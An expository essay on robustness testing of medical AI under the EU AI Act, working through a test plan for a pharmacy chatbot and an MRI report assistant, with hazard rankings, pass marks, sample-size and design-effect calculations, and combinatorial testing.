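The history of Article 15 of the AI Act supports broad wording. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already covered data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. At the time, most medical AI tools were classifiers, and ChatGPT had not been released. The broad wording also covers instructions hidden in a referral letter, which a rule that prescribed a test with altered pixels would have missed. Detailed rules can also encourage makers to train their models to pass the prescribed test.

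Xian and colleagues find that the AI Act recognises both natural and adversarial robustness but gives too little detail to guide tests in a particular field. Each manufacturer then has to devise its own test, and each notified body has to decide whether to accept it. One report-drafting tool might pass after a test with reworded requests, while another has to perform well on images from four makes of scanner.

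Driouich and colleagues show that a general questionnaire can miss important compliance gaps. The answers for two systems can look similar even though one has no accuracy measure and the other is no longer checked for accuracy after release. Experts found 37 gaps in 41 answers about nine AI systems, and seven of the nine had gaps in more than one area. The researchers work for Amadeus, a travel technology company, and device makers may do better because they already keep detailed technical files.

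Broad wording suits the law because amending an EU regulation takes years. But it works only if more specific requirements supplement it, and the standards meant to provide them are not ready. Until then, a written specification for each clinical task could provide some of that detail.

The table below matches the main requirements with tests. The Commission's decisions in 2027 and the revision of the device laws could still limit some of the AI Act duties listed for devices.

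| Requirement | Matching test | Pass mark | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR, Annex I: repeatable, reliable performance | Repeat identical cases, then test at new hospitals | None | Binding now |
| AI Act, Article 9: measures and thresholds set in advance | Compare results and their confidence intervals with a dated test plan | The maker must set one | Binding on devices from 2 August 2028 |
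| Article 15: accuracy | Test on unseen hospitals and report each patient group | "Appropriate" | Same date |
| Article 15: consistency over time | Rerun fixed cases after updates and add recent patients | None | Same date |
| Article 15: errors and faults | Degrade images, remove data, cut connections | "As resilient as possible" | Same date |
| Article 15: feedback loops | Simulate retraining and check against patients tested regardless of the model's output | None | Same date, only for systems that keep learning |
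| Article 15: data and model poisoning | Plant false records and triggers, and trace the data's origin | None | Same date, "where appropriate" |
| Article 15: hostile inputs | Run the same cases with and without attacks | None | Same date, "where appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 55: systemic risk | Adversarial testing of the general-purpose model | None | Binding on the model's provider since August 2025 |
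| Regulators' forum, 2025 | Independent test data, with results by subgroup | None | Voluntary |
| WHO, 2024 | Independent audits after release | None | Advice |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal proof that answers stay stable within a set distance | The user sets the distance | Voluntary |

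## Writing a robustness test plan for a particular clinical task

American and European rules leave the choice of robustness tests largely to the company that makes the product. Xian and colleagues propose filling this gap with a robustness specification for each task, which lists the conditions under which a model must maintain its performance. A chatbot that recommends cold remedies and a tool that drafts reports on brain scans would have different specifications, even if both used the same model.

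### What developers had tested by 2025

The proposal starts from a survey of over 50 models, in which the researchers recorded what robustness evidence the developers had presented:

| Evidence | Share of models |
|---|---|
| No robustness test | 31.4% |
| Consistent results on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Data from outside sites | 9.8% |
| Shifted data | 5.9% |
| Synthetic data | 3.9% |

These percentages fit a total of 51 models, so only five had results from outside sites and three from shifted data. Some models had several kinds of evidence, and some developers may have run tests they did not publish. Consistent results on several datasets are weak evidence if, for example, the datasets come from the same hospital.

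Pathology has improved since then. BIFOLD reports that PathoROB scores are published alongside accuracy for new models such as GenBio-PathFM. For medical imaging as a whole, the evidence still comes largely from public benchmarks, past patients' data and controlled settings, according to *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test*, an AlphaGalileo press release about a July 2026 review.

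### Mathematical distance or likely faults

Threat-based tests search for failures within a set distance of the original input, usually a number of edits for text. For an image, the distance is often Euclidean, where *x* is a pixel's brightness before the change and *x′* its brightness after it:

D = √[Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²]

Brightening every pixel of a 256 by 256 MRI image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes no difference to a radiologist, but the Euclidean distance from the original is √(65,536 × 0.01²), or 2.56. Painting out a small tumour by changing 100 pixels by 0.2 each gives a distance of √(100 × 0.2²), or 2.0. A search with a limit of 2.2 would exclude the harmless change and include the one that removes the tumour. The test would then count a model as unstable if it correctly changed its output because the tumour was gone.

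A priority-based test starts from the task instead. Xian and colleagues ask the tester to decide what is likely to degrade the input and which measure of performance must stay acceptable when that happens. For the MRI image, these might be movement during the scan and the share of tumours that the model reports. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers who can't rerun every test after a change run the most important ones first.

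*MedFM-Robust* (2026) gives the priority-based approach some support. It applied 40 kinds of perturbation, 28 of them specific to medicine, to five vision-language models and two models that outline structures in images. Nine of the 15 perturbations that most damaged the outlines were medical, and a tester using only general-purpose blur and noise would have missed them. The paper also claims that medical perturbations do disproportionate damage to outlining, but this count doesn't show that, because they made up 70% of the full list and only 60% of the worst 15.

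### The two example specifications

Xian and colleagues wrote specifications for two imaginary products. One is a chatbot that helps patients request over-the-counter medicines, and the other drafts reports from MRI scans.

| | Pharmacy chatbot | MRI report assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Up to 12 turns about primary care medicines | Up to 15 turns, comparing up to five images |
| Range of products or equipment | Products of the major drug companies | Scanners from the top four makers |
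| Imperfect input | Some patient information missing | Common image faults, and differences in scanning mode, contrast, cropping and resolution |
| Knowledge | Specialist vocabulary, drug combinations, doses, interactions, patient history, stock | Specialist vocabulary, major organs, where structures lie, the order in which signs of disease appear |
| Wording | Paraphrases and typing errors | Paraphrases and typing errors |
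| When it may or must decline | The patient won't give enough information, or wants a prescription drug | The image is too poor, or doesn't resemble human anatomy |
| Input that doesn't belong | Off-topic requests and non-existent drugs | Off-topic requests and images that are not MRI scans |

Each item should lead to a small number of measurable tests, and testers can create the cases by altering existing case reports or patient records. According to UCSF's *New Research Calls for Stronger Safety Tests in Biomedical AI* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own university, testers first identify the most critical failures for the task, then design tests that simulate them, and finally standardise the tests so that they connect with regulation.

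Deciding what to include in a list takes judgement. In an earlier version of their paper, Xian and colleagues called for scanners from the top ten makers instead of four. They don't explain either number, though the number of makers greatly affects the cost of the test.

### What a list leaves out

A list contains only the failures that someone thought of. None of the nine items in the pharmacy example concerns recognising an emergency, so a chatbot could pass all nine tests and still sell an antacid to a man who asks for one while having a heart attack. Neither list mentions patient groups, although the paper elsewhere recommends measuring the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

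Xian and colleagues expect a specification to grow as models gain abilities and risk assessments change. They also want to link it to incident reporting, so that users' reports can show which improvements a model needs. Incident reporting works well for frequent, mild failures, but the first report of a rare and dangerous failure may describe a patient who has already been harmed. Open-ended red teaming by clinicians and patients before release would find some, but not all, of these dangerous failures earlier.

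Attackers can exploit the gaps deliberately, since a published list shows them what nobody has tested. The paper covers poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection, and treats threat-based and priority-based tests as compatible, so a specification can include attacks, but neither example specification does. The paper also argues that, for efficiency, it is sufficient to focus on commonly anticipated problems. This is not sufficient for any product that reads outside documents, which also needs a separate security test because attackers look for uncommon inputs.

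The examples also lack pass marks. Both describe a product that has been "extensively tested" without giving a number of test cases or a tolerable number of failures. Xian and colleagues hope that specifications will help regulators set numerical risk thresholds, and they note that many biomedical uses have no agreed minimum level of safety. Until there is one, whoever adopts a list has to choose the numbers. The paper also doesn't apply either specification to a real product, so it provides no evidence that products that meet them fail less often in use.

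### Ranking the pharmacy chatbot's hazards

All frequencies, pass marks and results in the following example plan for the pharmacy chatbot are invented. A pharmacy chain expects the chatbot to have 100,000 conversations a year. The chatbot asks about symptoms and current medicines, then recommends a product or passes the patient to a pharmacist.

| Rank | Hazard | Worst likely harm | Conversations a year where it could arise |
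|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends a product that interacts with a prescription drug | Fatal bleeding | 3,000 |
| 2 | Recommends a cold remedy containing paracetamol to someone already taking it | Liver failure | 2,000 |
| 3 | Recommends an antacid for a possible heart attack | Death | 200 |
| 4 | Gives advice about a drug that does not exist | Delayed treatment | 500 |
| 5 | Recommends a product that is out of stock | A wasted trip | 8,000 |

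The last column shows how often the situation arises, which the chain can estimate from a sample of requests at its counters. The test has to measure how often the chatbot fails when it does.

Many organisations score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. That would give the wasted trip (1 × 5) the same score as the missed heart attack (5 × 1). The table therefore ranks hazards by severity and uses frequency only to order hazards of similar severity.

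### Choosing the changes

For the top hazard, a basic case might be a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants something for back pain. The chatbot should not recommend ibuprofen, which raises her risk of bleeding. Its answer should stay the same if she uses a brand name for warfarin, misspells it or mentions it only in her sixth message. The answer should change if the tester replaces warfarin with a hay fever tablet that is safe to take with ibuprofen. Without this second kind of case, a chatbot that never recommended ibuprofen would pass.

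A chatbot's knowledge of drug names also goes out of date. *CLINIC* (2025) tested language models with the names of drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training had ended. The pharmacy chain can repeat this test every few months and mix in invented names. The chatbot should look up a real new drug or pass the question to a pharmacist, and it should say that it can't find an invented one. *CLINIC* also found medical models less consistent than GPT-4o-mini and large open models, so a model trained for medicine needs these tests too.

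### Setting the pass mark

The chain should fix its acceptance criteria before testing, starting from how much harm it will tolerate. If it would accept at most 30 dangerous recommendations a year among the 3,000 conversations where an interaction is possible, the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

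(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If there are no failures in 300 cases, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below the 0.1% limit takes 3,000 cases without a failure. If the chain decides it can tolerate only three dangerous recommendations rather than 30, it needs ten times as many cases. It could instead add a conventional interaction checker that catches 90% of the chatbot's mistakes, but it would have to test the checker too.

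Requiring zero failures also rejects many good products. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 300 cases without a failure (0.998³⁰⁰). A test of 773 cases that allows up to three failures gives the same assurance about the 1% limit, and this chatbot would pass it 93% of the time.

The plan also needs a limit on excessive caution. For example, the chain might require the chatbot to handle at least 85% of routine requests by itself.

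### When 300 tests count as 19

The calculation above assumes independent cases, so it doesn't apply to 300 tests made by rewording each of ten cases 30 times. If the chatbot correctly answers one question about warfarin and ibuprofen, it will probably get most rewordings right too, so each additional one provides little evidence of how well it handles other drugs.

Suppose each case has *m* wordings, and the results for any two wordings of the same case have a correlation of ρ. If one result has variance σ², the sum of the *m* results contains *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ². The total is mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], compared with mσ² for independent results. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

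DE = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 30 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5. The 300 tests therefore carry about as much information as 19 independent ones (300 ÷ 15.5). Even if none of the 300 fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%.

Adding more wordings hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.5, ten cases can never be worth more than 20 independent tests (10 ÷ 0.5). The tester also has to estimate the correlation from an earlier test in which some answers failed, because it can't be calculated when every answer passes. The chain should therefore use a different patient and drug combination for each of its 773 cases, and measure the flip rate on a separate, smaller set with many wordings.

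A failure that occurs in 5% of runs of one case has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of not appearing in ten runs, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing a new case usually improves the estimate of the overall failure rate more than running an old one again. Repeats are still necessary to find out how many answers change by chance, and for a few cases in which a single failure could kill someone. Running the 20 most dangerous cases 59 times each takes 1,180 runs, which software can do overnight if the answers are easy to mark.

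### Covering combinations of changes

Changes can also interact. The chatbot might handle slang or a misspelt drug name alone but fail when a message contains both. Suppose the chain chooses six factors with three levels each: the style of writing, the form of the drug name, when the patient mentions it, the patient's age, the length of the conversation and what information is missing. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

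Testing every pair of levels takes far fewer. Each test contains one level of every factor, so it covers many pairs at once. Nine tests are enough for the first four factors:

| Test | Style | Drug name | Patient mentions the drug | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full sentences | Brand | At the start | 18–39 |
| 2 | Full sentences | Generic | Later | 65+ |
| 3 | Full sentences | Misspelt | Only if asked | 40–64 |
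| 4 | Brief notes | Brand | Later | 40–64 |
| 5 | Brief notes | Generic | Only if asked | 18–39 |
| 6 | Brief notes | Misspelt | At the start | 65+ |
| 7 | Slang | Brand | Only if asked | 65+ |
| 8 | Slang | Generic | At the start | 40–64 |
| 9 | Slang | Misspelt | Later | 18–39 |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their levels. The six factors form 15 pairs, each with nine pairs of levels, for a total of 135. Each test covers 15 pairs of levels, so nine tests would be enough if none overlapped, but some overlap is unavoidable and the smallest possible set has 12. Spreading the 773 cases over these 12 tests gives each one 64 or 65 cases.

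The method has a good record with conventional medical devices. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo) describes a review of 15 years of FDA recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had enough detail to show what triggered the fault, and testing all pairs could have detected 97% of those faults. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device that failed only when the altitude setting was zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

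Testing all pairs of conditions is not always enough. Three of the 109 faults needed more than two conditions to trigger them, and one needed four. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of spacecraft planning software in which testing all pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance. In the table above, no test combines slang, a misspelt name and a drug that the patient mentions only if asked. For any three factors, the 12 tests cover at most 12 of the 27 combinations, or 44%.

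These studies covered conventional software, in which the same conditions normally trigger the same fault every time. A language model might fail on a pair in only one run out of five, so a single test of that pair would miss the failure 80% of the time. The model may also respond to features that nobody thought to list as factors. Because the 12 combinations appear equally often in the test, the overall failure rate won't match the rate in real use, where misspelt slang may be rare. To estimate the real rate, the chain has to weight the results by how common each combination is in real use, or test a random sample of real requests.

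Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when the order of events matters, as it does in a 12-turn conversation. NIST has since developed a version for sequences, and its simplest form is easy to apply by hand. Five facts can be presented in 120 different orders, but testing one order and its reverse covers both orders of every pair.

### Deciding, and testing again after updates

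The chain then compares the results with the pass marks:

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with a prescription drug | At most 3 failures in 773 | 2 | Pass |
| Double dose of paracetamol | At most 3 failures in 773 | 9 | Fail. Add an automatic ingredient check |
| Possible heart attack | No failures in 300 | 1 | Fail. Send every chest complaint to a person |
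| Non-existent drug | At most 4 failures in 181 | 3 | Pass |
| Routine requests passed to a pharmacist | At most 60 in 400 | 48 | Pass |

A pass mark of at most four failures in 181 corresponds to a 5% limit on the failure rate, which is looser because the harm is smaller. A single missed heart attack should not become acceptable because the other 299 answers were good. Someone could easily argue that it is acceptable after seeing the results, so the plan needs to be signed and dated before the test begins.

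Both repairs could make the chatbot send more routine requests to a pharmacist, so the chain has to rerun the last test too. The failed tests need new cases, since the developer may have fixed only the cases the chatbot got wrong. The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A chatbot whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each time, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

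The chain has to retest after updates to the model, its instructions or its drug database, and after less obvious changes such as a move to new servers. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) examines whether a model gives the same prediction with the same confidence for the same image after moving to a different computing environment. The retraining method also matters. In *MedFM-Robust*, models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters, lost nearly twice as much performance under perturbation as fully retrained ones.

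The quickest check is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the product, dose and referral in each answer, ignoring differences in phrasing. If 40 of the 773 recommendations change, pharmacists need to read only those 40. The developer will gradually become familiar with these cases, so a new model version should also be tested on fresh ones for the three most dangerous hazards. If only the stock list changes, the stock test might be enough. Incidents reported by patients and staff, and variations on them, should become new test cases.

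### How the plan changes for an MRI assistant

The MRI assistant's hazards include missing a bleed in the brain, putting a tumour on the wrong side and describing a change from an earlier scan that the model never received. How these hazards rank depends on whether radiologists read every scan or only those whose draft report describes an abnormality.

A pharmacist can write a new case in minutes, but an MRI case needs a scan from a real patient. One scan may contain 100 images, so 300 patients may provide 30,000 images but at most 300 independent cases. Patients from the same hospital share scanners and staff, which lowers the number further. With 100 patients from each of three hospitals and a correlation of only 0.05 between patients at the same hospital, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, and the 300 patients count as about 50 independent cases. With ten patients from each of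 30 hospitals, they would count as about 207. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore add hospitals before adding more patients from the same hospitals.

Showing a failure rate below 1% for each scanner maker takes 300 cases with no failures per maker, or 1,200 for the four makers in the published specification and 3,000 for the ten in the earlier version. If bleeds appear in 2% of scans, a random sample of 300 contains about six, so the tester has to deliberately collect scans with bleeds, plus scans without them to measure false alarms.

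A failure rate below 1% may also be unrealistic, because radiologists miss findings too. A better test would have radiologists and the assistant read the same scans, with a limit set beforehand on how much worse the assistant may do on each serious finding. The reference answer should then come from a source other than those radiologists' reports, such as a later scan or an operation.

Testers can't create MRI test cases for every combination of conditions, as they can with text, because software can't reproduce another maker's scanner. If the hospitals have no scans of children taken on one maker's scanners, the tester should record that combination as untested, and the intended use should exclude it until someone tests it.

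Xian and colleagues' MRI list should also include checks such as swapping the scan for another patient's, removing the earlier scan and hiding instructions in the image, because experiments with similar models have exposed failures in these situations. Xian and colleagues do suggest a useful test of whether a model recognises missing information: showing it a chest X-ray and asking about a knee injury. For the MRI assistant, the equivalent is a brain scan with a question about the spine.

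### Who should write, run and check the plan

The people who do a clinical task know which faults to expect, so they should write the list of hazards with doctors, patients and someone who understands the model. Pharmacists, for example, hear how customers mispronounce drug names, and radiographers know which patients can't lie still. Xian and colleagues want the wider research community to endorse specifications, which would let hospitals compare products tested against the same list. Each hospital would still have to add its own scanners, languages and patient groups to the list.

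The product's maker can run most of the tests, since it has the staff and full access to the product. When a product combines several models or tools, each part may need its own specification, and so does the whole product. If a chatbot's language model, interaction checker and stock database are each right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right at once only about 97% of the time.

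Test results are useful even to a hospital that can't change the model. According to Xian and colleagues, users can use them to choose more reliable prompts at low cost, or to learn at moderate cost how far to trust the model on each task. Model providers can also use them to choose a training method or model design, at high cost.

A developer with a release date to meet has a motive to call a failure an exception, so someone independent should hold the final test cases, mark the answers without knowing which version produced them, and compare the results with the dated plan. Xian and colleagues name independent third parties among those who could take part in testing, though one of these researchers co-founded PRISM Eval, a company that evaluates AI models, and might gain from more outside testing.

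Before switching the product on, the hospital or pharmacy should run a small test with its own equipment and recent cases. Sixty cases without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 5%. A test this size can catch a badly connected scanner or a missing drug list, but it can't confirm a claimed failure rate of 1%, so the buyer still depends on the larger test for that.
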